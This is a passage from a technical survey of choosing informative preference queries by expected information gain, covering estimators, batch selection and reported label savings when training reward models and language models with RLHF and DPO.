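Scoring every candidate with the same posterior samples reduces these problems because the error the candidates share cancels when their scores are compared. If the errors in any two queries' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the part that differs between queries has a standard deviation of 0.006 bits, and the inflation from picking the highest-scoring query falls from 0.077 to 0.024 bits. Achieving the same improvement with independent samples would take ten times as many of them.

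Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, score every design on the same eight parameter samples, then add more samples eight at a time. After each addition, they compute the sample-by-sample differences between the leader's score and each rival's, and resample those differences many times to estimate the probability that the leader is really better. They eliminate a rival once this probability has exceeded 99% three times in a row.

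In a test with ten designs, the best two had EIGs of 8.49 and 8.08 nats. The procedure found the best one in all 1,000 runs, using about a hundredth of the model evaluations a standard method needed for the same reliability. The tests used engineering and medical models, not preference queries. A large pool of comparisons would contain many near-ties, and the procedure would keep evaluating them until a single design is left. A learner could save computation by stopping once the remaining queries differ by less than, say, 0.01 bits.

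Dinkel and colleagues also found that the direction of an estimator's bias affects the ranking. An estimator exaggerates the differences between designs if its inner average leaves out the parameters that produced the answer, and compresses the differences if the average includes them. For the best two of 12 ways to load a metal specimen, the estimates with 1,000 samples were 26.2 and 17.7 nats without those parameters, and 6.7 and 6.3 nats with them. The second pair is close to that estimator's ceiling of $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. A single comparison yields far less information than that, so the compression hardly matters for preference queries of this kind.

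### Following the gradient

If the options can vary continuously, a program can improve a query step by step. For a linear reward and a choice between two options, write $x$ for the difference between their features, $p_\theta$ for the probability of $A$ under parameters $\theta$, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_\theta$ over the posterior. Differentiating the BALD form gives

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{EIG} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\left(\theta\cdot x - \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)\theta\right].$$

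Posterior samples are enough to estimate this average. If the two options are identical, $x$ and the gradient are both zero, so the search has to start with two different options. If the average prediction is 50/50, the logarithm is zero, and making $x$ longer always raises the EIG. The search therefore tends to push the two options apart until it reaches a limit, such as the robot's top speed.

*Gradient-based stochastic optimization methods in Bayesian experimental design* (Huan and Marzouk, 2012) describes two ways to use gradients of a Monte Carlo estimate. The Robbins-Monro method draws new samples at every step. Sample average approximation draws one set of samples and keeps it fixed, which makes the estimate a deterministic function that a quasi-Newton optimiser can maximise. The optimiser then finds the query that scores highest on those particular samples, so its score is inflated,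 like that of the top-scoring query in a pool, and needs checking with fresh samples.

For sliders, long rankings and batches, the program may also have to fit an approximation to an unknown distribution. Older methods estimated the EIG at one query, passed the estimate to a separate optimiser and started again at the next query. Foster and colleagues instead improve the query and the approximation together in a single ascent on a lower bound. With the posterior bound, each step first improves the fitted posterior $g$ on simulated parameters $\theta_n$ and answers $y_n$. It then moves the query $q$ along

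$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log g(\theta_n\mid y_n)\;\nabla_q\log p(y_n\mid\theta_n,q).$$

This is a score-function gradient. A simulated choice jumps from $A$ to $B$ as the query changes, so it has no useful derivative, but its probability changes smoothly and can be differentiated. If $A$ has probability 0.73 under some $\theta$, the derivative of the log probability with respect to $x$ is $0.27\,\theta$ after answer $A$ and $-0.73\,\theta$ after answer $B$. These average to zero, so only the factor $\log g$ makes the expected gradient nonzero, and the estimate is noisy. For a single comparison, summing over both answers, as the exact formula above does, is better. The score-function gradient is more useful when there are too many possible answers to list.

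Foster and colleagues report that the joint ascent consistently found better designs than two-stage methods, with the largest gains in high-dimensional problems. *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020) uses multilevel Monte Carlo to estimate the gradient of the EIG itself without bias, which avoids the error introduced by a bound.

In robotics, the search is over the controls that produce the two trajectories. For an arm with seven joints, moving for 20 time steps, each pair has 280 control values. The EIG is not a concave function of these values, so an optimiser can stop at a poor local optimum. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, kept their simulated trajectories short to make this search possible. Even so, the search could not produce queries for a Fetch arm in a reasonable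 time. In a lunar lander task and a tossing task, it produced poor queries, and the robot learned better when it chose queries from a pool of random trajectories.

### Bayesian optimisation and baskets of goods

Bayesian optimisation needs no gradients. It fits a Gaussian process to the queries scored so far and uses it to predict the EIG of any other query, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then scores a query with a high predicted EIG, a large uncertainty or both. The method can handle noisy scores and several local peaks, and it suits problems with a handful of dimensions where each score takes a lot of computation.

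*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* used it in an experiment on consumer preferences. A simulated shopper compares two baskets, each with between 0 and 100 units of three goods, so a query has six dimensions. The shopper answers with a slider. The value of a basket $b$ is

$$U(b) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i\, b_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to one and $\rho$ sets how easily one good can replace another. The learner wants to find $\alpha$, $\rho$ and a third quantity, $u$, which measures how strongly the shopper reacts to a difference in value. The noise in the answer grows with the distance between the baskets.

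Random search rarely finds a good query. If one basket is much better, the shopper moves the slider to one end, which reveals little about their tastes. With equal weights and $\rho = 1$, two random baskets typically differ in value by about 24, and at the prior median of $u$, a difference of 2 is enough to put the slider within 1% of its end. Nearly identical baskets are also uninformative, because the shopper will be indifferent whatever their tastes. The most informative pairs have almost equal value but a moderately different mix of goods.

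The experiment compared random queries with queries chosen by two searches, one using the marginal bound to score queries and the other using nested Monte Carlo (NMC). Both searches used the same Bayesian optimiser and time limit. Over ten runs, queries chosen with the marginal bound reduced posterior entropy fastest and brought the estimates close to the true parameters soonest. Random queries taught the learner almost nothing. NMC did particularly badly in the early rounds, when the posterior was still wide and NMC's estimates of information gain were least accurate.

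Both searches used the same optimiser, so the difference came from the quality of the scores. However, the shopper's answers came from the same model the learner assumed. The posterior was also a factorised approximation, so ignored correlations could account for part of the reported fall in entropy. The errors in the estimated parameters are stronger evidence because they do not depend on that entropy.

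### Building a pair from the posterior

A program can sometimes skip the search almost entirely. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, describe each person by an ideal point in a space of options and assume that people prefer options closer to it. In the coffee example, the point might be a preferred height and speed for the cup. Their method, Info-Synth, represents the posterior by its mean and covariance and constructs a pair in three steps:

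1. Put the midpoint of the pair at the posterior mean, which makes both answers equally likely.
2. Separate the two options along the direction in which the posterior is widest.
3. Search over a single number, the distance between the options, for the value that makes the answer most predictable to someone who knows the ideal point.

If the robot is unsure mainly about height and its mean estimate is 40 centimetres, it offers one trajectory above 40 and another equally far below.

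The third step needs a changed model of the answers. Under the usual model, a larger gap makes the answer more reliable, so the search would always choose extreme options. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people also find it hard to compare two options that are both far from what they want. The probability of choosing $p$ over $q$ when the ideal point is $w$ becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w-q\|^2-\|w-p\|^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\|w-q\|^4+\|w-p\|^4}}\right),$$

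where $\sigma_0$ sets the noise. Answers are now close to random both when the options almost coincide and when they are very far apart, so the best distance lies in between.

With 500 items in four dimensions and 1,000 posterior samples, scoring all 124,750 pairs takes about 500 million operations, while the main computation in Info-Synth takes about 16,000. Info-Synth is not guaranteed to find the best pair, because it fixes the midpoint to maximise the entropy of the answer and only then reduces the expected entropy given the ideal point. A query with slightly unequal answer probabilities could have a higher EIG, as happened with the Gaussian posterior and a linear reward.

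If the person can only compare existing items, the program has to replace the constructed pair with a real one. Taking the item nearest to each constructed option can change the pair's midpoint and direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead filter the available pairs by how much less information they would give than the ideal pair, then compute the EIG of those that remain. In ten dimensions with 100 items, this filter did as well as scoring every pair and took less time, while a method based on nearest neighbours stopped improving. With many dimensions, they use a simpler filter based on the midpoint and direction. On Reddit summaries, each represented by 128 numbers, the simpler filter came close to a full search in much less time, but the test covered only one user.

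They also tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, with controller settings as the options. Info-Synth gave the lowest tracking error in every test, although choosing from a pool sometimes did about as well. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) constructs pairs for a similar purpose by generating new trajectories with the controller it has learned so far.

### Choosing a batch

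Asking one question at a time makes the person wait for a new search after every answer, and it prevents several people from answering at once. A program can instead choose ten queries together, but the ten highest-scoring queries tend to be redundant, as they were for the Reddit summaries. The earlier comparison, on which half the posterior gives $A$ a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, is worth 0.53 bits, and so is a near copy with one trajectory moved by a centimetre. Asking both is worth only 0.74 bits, because the second answer mostly repeats the first. Asking the original and an unrelated query worth 0.36 bits gives 0.89 bits, but choosing the queries with the highest individual scores would select the two near copies.

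The joint EIG accounts for this overlap, but there are too many batches to check. Biyik and colleagues start from 500,000 random pairs and keep the 200 with the highest individual EIG. Those 200 pairs can still form about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ batches of ten, and each joint EIG is a sum over 1,024 answer patterns.

Choosing queries greedily avoids most of this work. The program picks the best query, then the query that adds the most to the joint EIG, and so on. When the whole batch is chosen before any answers arrive, a query adds less information as the batch grows, which guarantees that the greedy batch provides at least 63% of the best batch's information. *BatchBALD* selects images this way. With 1,000 posterior samples, building a batch of ten from 200 comparisons takes about 400 million operations, slightly fewer than scoring the pool of 500,000 once.

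Biyik and colleagues did not test this greedy joint method. They compared five rules that use only individual EIGs and the distances between feature differences, and one random search on the joint EIG:

| Rank | Method | How it picks ten queries from the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Determinantal point process | Adds queries one at a time to make a determinant as large as possible |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Finds the two most similar queries, drops the one with the lower EIG, and repeats |
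| 3 | Simulated annealing | Searches randomly for a high joint EIG within a time limit |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | Forms ten clusters from the outermost queries and takes the most central query of each |
| 5 | Medoids | Does the same with all 200 queries |
| 6 | Top scores | Takes the ten highest EIGs |

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets that favours varied ones. Here it uses a matrix with entries

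$$L_{ij} = e_i\,S_{ij}\,e_j, \qquad S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the EIG of query $i$, $x_i$ is its feature difference and $s$ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. (A general version raises the EIGs to a power, which sets their importance relative to variety.) For two queries the determinant is $e_1^2e_2^2(1-S_{12}^2)$. If the near copies have a similarity of 0.99 and the unrelated queries 0.1, the varied pair's determinant is 23 times as large.

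This distance wrongly treats a comparison and the same comparison with its options swapped as far apart, since their feature differences are $x$ and $-x$. Adding the similarity between each query and the swapped version of the other would correct this. The filter also limits variety, because no rule can build a varied batch if the 200 highest-scoring queries are all similar.

The comparison used five simulated robot tasks with 100 random reward functions each. The learner asked 60 questions, or 90 in the lunar lander task, and the simulated people never made mistakes. The determinantal method learned significantly faster than every other method in four tasks, and successive elimination did best in the lunar lander task. The random search had the right objective but ranked third because it was given only as much time as the slowest of the other methods took.

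Batch methods took between 2.9 and 3.7 seconds per query, while optimising one pair of trajectories at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the batch methods, because they chose from a ready-made pool while the other method searched a continuous space. Batches still save time when both methods use the same pool, because the program samples the posterior and scores the candidates only once for every ten questions.

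The drawback of batches is that later questions in a batch cannot be chosen using the earlier answers. In their original work on batches, Bıyık and Sadigh extended the guarantee for volume removal to this case, but the guarantee is ten times weaker for batches of ten. The proof assumes that only the best query in each batch removes any volume, so the real loss should be much smaller. Bıyık and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because early answers change the posterior most.

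### Questions in words

No program can list every question it could ask in ordinary language, and a sentence has no gradient to follow. The practical approach is to have a language model write some candidate questions and then score them. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model writes a varied set of hypotheses about the person, such as paragraphs describing different tastes in films.
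2. The program removes any hypothesis under which one of the person's past answers would have been very unlikely, and gives the rest equal weight.
3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question, the model predicts the answer under every hypothesis, and the single-loop formula turns these probabilities into an EIG.

The hypotheses serve as posterior samples. Weighting them equally is crude, because a hypothesis that barely passes the filter counts as much as one that predicted every answer. The search is also limited to the questions the model writes.

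Choudhury and colleagues first tested the method on Twenty Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things to guess. The table averages the success rates over these three sets and six language models.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71% |
| Entropy of the answer instead of EIG | 58% |
| EIG computed from uncertainty about the hypotheses | 42% |
| Language model picks from the same candidate questions | 39% |
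| Language model simply asks questions | 30% |
| EIG without filtering the hypotheses | 27% |

The last row shows how much the search depends on the posterior. Without the filter, many hypotheses contradicted earlier answers, and choosing questions by EIG did slightly worse than letting the model generate questions freely. The third row uses the parameter-entropy form, which would equal the BALD form for a consistent probability model. But a language model's predictions are not consistent, and its uncertainty over a few possible answers is more reliable than its uncertainty over a huge set of hypotheses.

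In the second test, which was about preferences, a language model played 200 people with different tastes in films, and the system could ask each person five questions before recommending ten films. The full method led to better-rated recommendations than prompting the model to ask questions, even when the questions and answers came from different language models. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer did no better than prompting, because many answers about taste are uncertain even when the questioner knows the person's profile. Language models gave all the answers in both tests, so the results do not show how much the method would help with real people.

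## Measured gains in preference data for language models

Reported savings from choosing which comparisons to label range from zero to more than 90% of the labels, though the largest figure also reflects other changes to the training. The experiments differ in the rule that picks the comparisons, in who labels them, and in whether the researchers test the reward model or the language model trained with it. Few of the rules estimate expected information gain, and some of the largest gains came from rules that use other criteria.

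### The usual experiment and its selection rules

Most of the experiments have the same steps:

1. Collect a pool of prompts, each with two or more responses.
2. Score candidate pairs of responses with a selection rule and pick a batch.
3. Get labels from people or from a judge model, which is a reward model or language model that stands in for a person.
4. Retrain, and return to step 2 until the labels run out.
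5. Compare the result with random selection at the same number of labels.

Some researchers measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Others measure the quality of the trained language model, often by its win rate (how often a judge prefers its responses to those of the model it started from). The language model can be trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the reward model's scores as a training signal, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

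If a selection rule's pairs reach a given accuracy with 7,000 labels and random pairs need 10,000, the rule saves 30% of the labels. Many papers instead report the difference in accuracy at the same number of labels. Accuracy usually rises slowly once a model has thousands of labels, so a gain of one percentage point can correspond to a large saving in labels.

| Rule | Pairs it selects | Relation to EIG |
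|---|---|---|
| D-optimal score | Those that should most shrink a Gaussian over the final layer's weights | Approximates EIG |
| *BatchBALD* | A batch whose answers together should reveal most about the parameters | Estimates the EIG of the batch |
| Variance of predicted probabilities | Those on which ensemble members disagree | Ranks pairs much as EIG does if their average predictions are similar |
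| Gradient uncertainty | Those least like the pairs already labelled | Leaves out how predictable the answer is |
| Width of the probability range | Those with the widest range of plausible probabilities | Measures uncertainty, but not EIG |
| Width minus margin | Those where the better response is still in doubt | Not EIG |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | Not EIG |
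| Quality gap | One response that could be very good and one that could be very bad | Not EIG |
| Response entropy and reward margin | Those with varied responses and a large predicted gap | Not EIG |

### Effects on reward-model accuracy

In an early test with human labels, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), none of three rules for choosing comparisons significantly beat random selection over five training runs. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned an ensemble of 417-million-parameter language models on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Every member started from the same pre-trained weights, with its own random final layer and its own random half of the data. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one with the highest score, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One rule scored comparisons by the variance of the predicted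 probabilities, and another by the unpredictability of the answer. The third, Thompson sampling, picked the comparison that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

To find out why, they replaced the people with a model trained on all the human labels, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement on a comparison and its actual error was at most 0.36. For a rough sense of how much this limits query selection, suppose a query's score has a correlation of 0.36 with its usefulness, and both are normally distributed. The top-scoring query out of 16 is then expected to be 0.64 standard deviations more useful than average, compared with 1.77 for the most useful query.

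Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model. Fine-tuning needs fewer labels because the model stays close to its pre-trained weights, but this also keeps the members close to each other. Redundant queries may have contributed too, since Melo and colleagues saved labels on the same summaries only after adding a reward for varied prompts.

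Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) did not use an ensemble in *Reviving The Classics*. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B to turn each prompt and response into a vector, and trained a small network with three hidden layers on these vectors. Their D-optimal score treats only the weights of the network's final layer as uncertain, but they retrained all the layers after every batch.

Finding the exact D-optimal batch would mean searching through a huge number of subsets. Shen and colleagues instead start with every candidate included and calculate how much the determinant would change if they gave one candidate slightly less weight. This ranks the candidates by

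$$\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_i^\top M^{-1}x_i, \qquad M = \sum_j \hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)\,x_jx_j^\top,$$

where $x_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of preferring the first, and the sum covers all candidates. A pair scores low if many others in the pool differ in the same way. Two near copies of an unusual pair can still both score high, so the shortcut removes only some of the redundancy.

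Shen and colleagues used Anthropic's collections of helpful and harmless dialogues, with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses to each. In every round, their program drew 500 prompts, which give 22,500 possible pairs of responses, and requested between 125 and 1,000 labels from a public reward model. They tested how well their own reward model ranked 500 responses to each new prompt, and how highly the public model scored its top choice.

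The study compared eight methods over five runs, including random selection, two versions of the D-optimal score and *BatchBALD*. The two D-optimal versions, one of which also counts the information in earlier answers, did best on both tests and varied less between runs. Both also improved with smaller batches. Frequent retraining is practical here because it takes only a few minutes with 10,000 labels.

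*BatchBALD* estimates the EIG of a batch more directly than the D-optimal score, but it requires a posterior over the whole network. Shen and colleagues suggest that fitting the earlier layers and treating only the last one as uncertain may be more robust. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved every method. The public reward model can easily rank a recipe against an answer about tax, but people may find such comparisons hard.

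A reward model may only need to predict which response is better, without knowing by how much. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore score a pair by

$$D(x) - |\hat\theta\cdot x|,$$

where $\hat\theta\cdot x$ is the estimated reward difference and $D(x)$ is the distance from the estimate to either end of its confidence interval. The score is positive only when the interval contains zero, so that the better response is still in doubt.

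Maximizing EIG can select a different pair than this rule does. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 0.2 with $D = 0.5$, and another has an estimated difference of 3 with $D = 2$. Their scores are 0.3 and −1, so the rule selects the first pair. If $D$ is two standard deviations, the first pair has an EIG of about 0.01 bits and the second about 0.04, so maximizing EIG selects the second.

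Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one based on uncertainty alone. In their example, the learner must find the signs of $d$ independent weights, all equal to 1 except for one small weight $\varepsilon$. The uncertainty rule needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and theirs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 1,000 labels compared with 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

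The paper also proves a near-optimality result, but for a more complicated algorithm. The main term in the number of labels that algorithm needs is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. The factor is about 3 if no true reward gap exceeds 3, and about 50 if gaps can reach 6. The proof assumes a linear reward and a correct model of the answers.

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, using a linear reward on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model. The learner requested 50 labels at a time, and results were averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random and D-optimal selection. D-optimal selection improved quickly and then levelled off, while selecting the least predictable pairs started slowly and nearly caught up. The reward models also chose the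 best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the choices made with the simple rule higher on average, though some confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, generate new responses during training. They apply the Laplace approximation to about 512 final-layer weights of a reward model built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To choose the first response in a pair, they draw a reward function from the posterior and pick the response it scores highest. The second is either another strong response or the one that makes the predicted preference most uncertain, and a setting controls the mix of these two criteria. A larger reward model supplied the labels.

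| Labels | Random pairs | Uncertain rival | Equal mix | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The percentages are accuracies on held-out comparisons. All versions beat random pairs, but the evidence is weak. Random selection did slightly worse with the larger budget than with the smaller one, despite having two and a half times as many labels, which suggests that training was noisy. The largest gain comes from a single run of the strong-rival criterion, which does not use the variance. The uncertain-rival criterion gained less than 4 points at either budget. Cercola and colleagues did not test the language model trained with these reward models.

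### Effects on the trained language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways to choose the two responses in a query. Double Thompson sampling, which picks each response with the probability that it is the best, did better than their other methods and reached high performance with far fewer queries than standard practice. They updated only the reward model, not the language model.

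Asghari and colleagues later updated both the reward model and the language model, in that order, after each batch of 64 choices. They started from a Gemma model and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. They simulated human choices by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, using scores from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

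Query selection explains only part of that tenfold gain. Offline RLHF compares only responses from the original language model, while the new method keeps comparing responses from the model as it improves. The new method also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which stops performance from collapsing later in training. The paper's own online method gives a clearer comparison for query selection, because it uses the same updates and added constant but labels two random responses out of 16. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF, which requires extrapolating the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used.

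Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, base their rule on the language model that they are training. DPO implies a reward for every response, and they compute how this reward would change with the model's weights. For a pair whose gradients differ by $g$, the score is

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where $V$ sums $gg^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. The quantity under the root is like the variance of a reward difference under a Gaussian approximation. The D-optimal score multiplies that variance by $p(1-p)$, which this rule leaves out. The gradients are too large to store for every candidate, so the program computes them for a small set of added weights and projects them at random onto 8,192 dimensions.

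In each round, the program chose 50 of 3,000 pairs of new responses. The rule led to responses with higher average rewards than random selection did for Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, on summarisation and question-answering tasks, though the methods ended with similar rewards on summaries with Llama-2. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the responses, on 100 prompts per task, so the test does not show whether people would prefer them.

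Lin and colleagues also found that the best preference data depend on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two data sets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. One preference set gave one version its highest win rate and the other its lowest. Comparisons chosen for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

### Uncertain pairs or large quality gaps

Melikidze and colleagues compared rules for selecting response pairs by uncertainty and by quality gap in the same system. For each prompt, 30 language models of widely different sizes each wrote a response, and each rule selected one pair. A judge model rated both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average counted as preferred. They then trained a reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO, both from the same eight-billion-parameter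 model.

Their InfoMax rule picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. They also introduced two rules that favor large gaps between the responses. DRTS draws two reward functions from the posterior, then picks the best response under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response beats the other. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The language-model column averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model column uses a fifth.

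| Pairs chosen by | Gain of the language model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as significant. By that standard, InfoMax produced a significantly worse language model than random selection, and its small advantage for the reward model falls just short of the threshold. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It tends to compare two good responses, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

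Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs chosen by the two gap rules produced better language models than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels, two thirds of the full data set, to match the results of training on all of it. Most of the advantage in language models came from two benchmarks, which test truthfulness and general preference. On mathematics and instruction following, DRTS beat random selection by 2 to 3 points.

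InfoMax is an imperfect test of EIG because it can count a harmless offset between heads as uncertainty. A better estimate of EIG might have chosen better pairs, but it could also have missed the large gaps that helped the language model, since a pair with a predictable answer has a low EIG.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) provides the main counter-evidence. Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, which generates new responses from the current model throughout training. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples each. The judges ranged from a weak reward model, DeBERTa, to OpenAI's GPT-5. Besides the win rate, the researchers measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the models' general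 abilities.

The rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs among them whose DPO-implied rewards differ most. Random selection had a higher average win rate than this rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. The table shows four of these combinations, each averaged over three runs, with the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

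| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

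In the third row, a collapse occurred with random selection but not with active selection. Oh and colleagues consider avoiding this collapse the clearest benefit of active selection, mainly for weaker models. But in the fourth row, the collapse occurred with active selection. Each setting has only three runs, so one failed run can cause most of the difference between the two methods.

A model can also have a high win rate even though its responses have collapsed. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a safety reward model, the responses grew shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet Gemma-2B's win rate under the judge was above 70%.

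The active rule took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. There is no reason to spend the extra time without a better result. It could be worthwhile if the rule worked and people supplied the labels, since Gleave and Irving assume that a person takes five minutes to make one comparison of summaries, which is longer than the extra time for a whole cycle.

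The rule contains no estimate of uncertainty about the reward, so these results do not show that EIG fails. High response entropy means the model could write many different things, but the learner may still be sure which of them people prefer. When the reward difference is large, the learner already expects a particular answer, so the EIG is usually low.

Lin and colleagues tested an earlier rule of the same kind. It worked well with Gemma but did worse than random selection with Llama-2. They suggest that labelling pairs with large predicted differences helps at first by correcting the model's many confident mistakes, but teaches it little later, when most of its confident predictions are right. Oh and colleagues tested only this kind of rule and no model above seven billion parameters, but their results show that random pairs of new responses can be a strong baseline, which any rule based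 on EIG would also have to beat.

### The studies compared

| Study | Posterior approximation | Rule | Baseline | Labels saved | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble of fine-tuned models | Variance and two others | Random pairs | None | Fine-tuning every member |
| Shen and colleagues | Gaussian over the last layer | D-optimal | Random pairs and five other rules | Better ranking at equal labels | A few minutes of retraining per batch |
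| Zhao and Jun | Confidence intervals for a linear reward | Width minus margin | Random pairs and four other rules | Higher accuracy at equal labels | Low, since the language model is frozen |
| Cercola and colleagues | Laplace over the last layer | Thompson sampling with a strong or uncertain rival | Random pairs | 3.6 to 8.6 points more accuracy at equal labels, with the best setting | Curvature of about 512 weights |
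| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Ten small heads | Double Thompson sampling | Standard sampling of responses | Many | One pass through the language model per response |
| Asghari and colleagues | 100 small heads | Variance | Offline RLHF | More than 90%, partly from other changes | Sixteen responses per prompt |
| Lin and colleagues | Gradients of the language model | Gradient uncertainty | Random pairs and two other rules | Higher reward at equal labels | A gradient for every candidate |
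| Melikidze and colleagues | Ensemble of small heads | Large quality gap | Random pairs and other rules | At least five sixths for language models, a third for reward models | Thirty responses per prompt |
| Oh and colleagues | None | Response entropy and reward margin | Random pairs | None | 20 times as long per cycle |

### Why the results differ

One possible reason is the pool of candidate pairs, since a rule can only choose among the pairs in it. Gleave and Irving's program chose from 16 pairs at a time. Thirty responses to one prompt form 435 pairs, and Lin and colleagues chose from 3,000. Gleave and Irving warn that newly written summaries might make more informative comparisons than the ones in their pool. But new responses alone are clearly not enough, because Oh and colleagues also used them.

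The variety of the responses may matter more than whether they are new. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models, some much better than others, so choosing pairs with large predicted gaps in quality could yield pairs with real gaps. Responses from a single model are more alike, so a large predicted gap between them is more likely to be a prediction error. This could explain why choosing pairs with large predicted gaps worked in one study and failed in the other, though nobody has tested both pools with the same selection rule.

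Human labels also make gains harder to obtain. Gleave and Irving found no benefit with human labels, Melo and colleagues needed the variety term to save labels on Reddit summaries, and Zhou and Biyik found no benefit from choosing questions in robotics. Annotators disagree with each other, whereas a judge model applies one reward function to every pair, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. However, Zhao and Jun improved accuracy with human labels, and Oh and colleagues got a null result with judge models. A direct test would compare the same selection rules on the same pairs, using both human and judge labels. Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a model to check the ensemble's uncertainty, but did not repeat the selection experiment.

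The best-supported explanation is that a good reward model and a good language model need different data. In the last row of the table from Melikidze and colleagues, every pair contains one response from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion, and the larger model's response is always labeled as better. EIG measures only the information the label provides about the reward, so it is zero for these pairs because their labels are fixed in advance. Yet training on them produced the best language model in the table and by far the worst reward model. DPO learns from the text of the two responses as well as from the label, so a pair can improve the language model even when its label is already known.

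This explanation has limits too. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods, the fixed pairs did much worse, while random pairs did well if there were enough of them. Oh and colleagues found that the win rate measured by a judge can rise while the model gets worse, so part of a measured gain may also depend on the judge.

The baselines differ in strength. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving would be smaller against a baseline that also used new responses and continual updates. Cercola and colleagues' baseline was only 5 to 6 points better than guessing. Oh and colleagues changed only the selection of pairs, keeping the prompts, the number of labels and the training the same. This makes their baseline harder to beat and their comparison easier to interpret. Testing a rule that estimates EIG with the same controls would show how much the choice of queries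 alone contributes.
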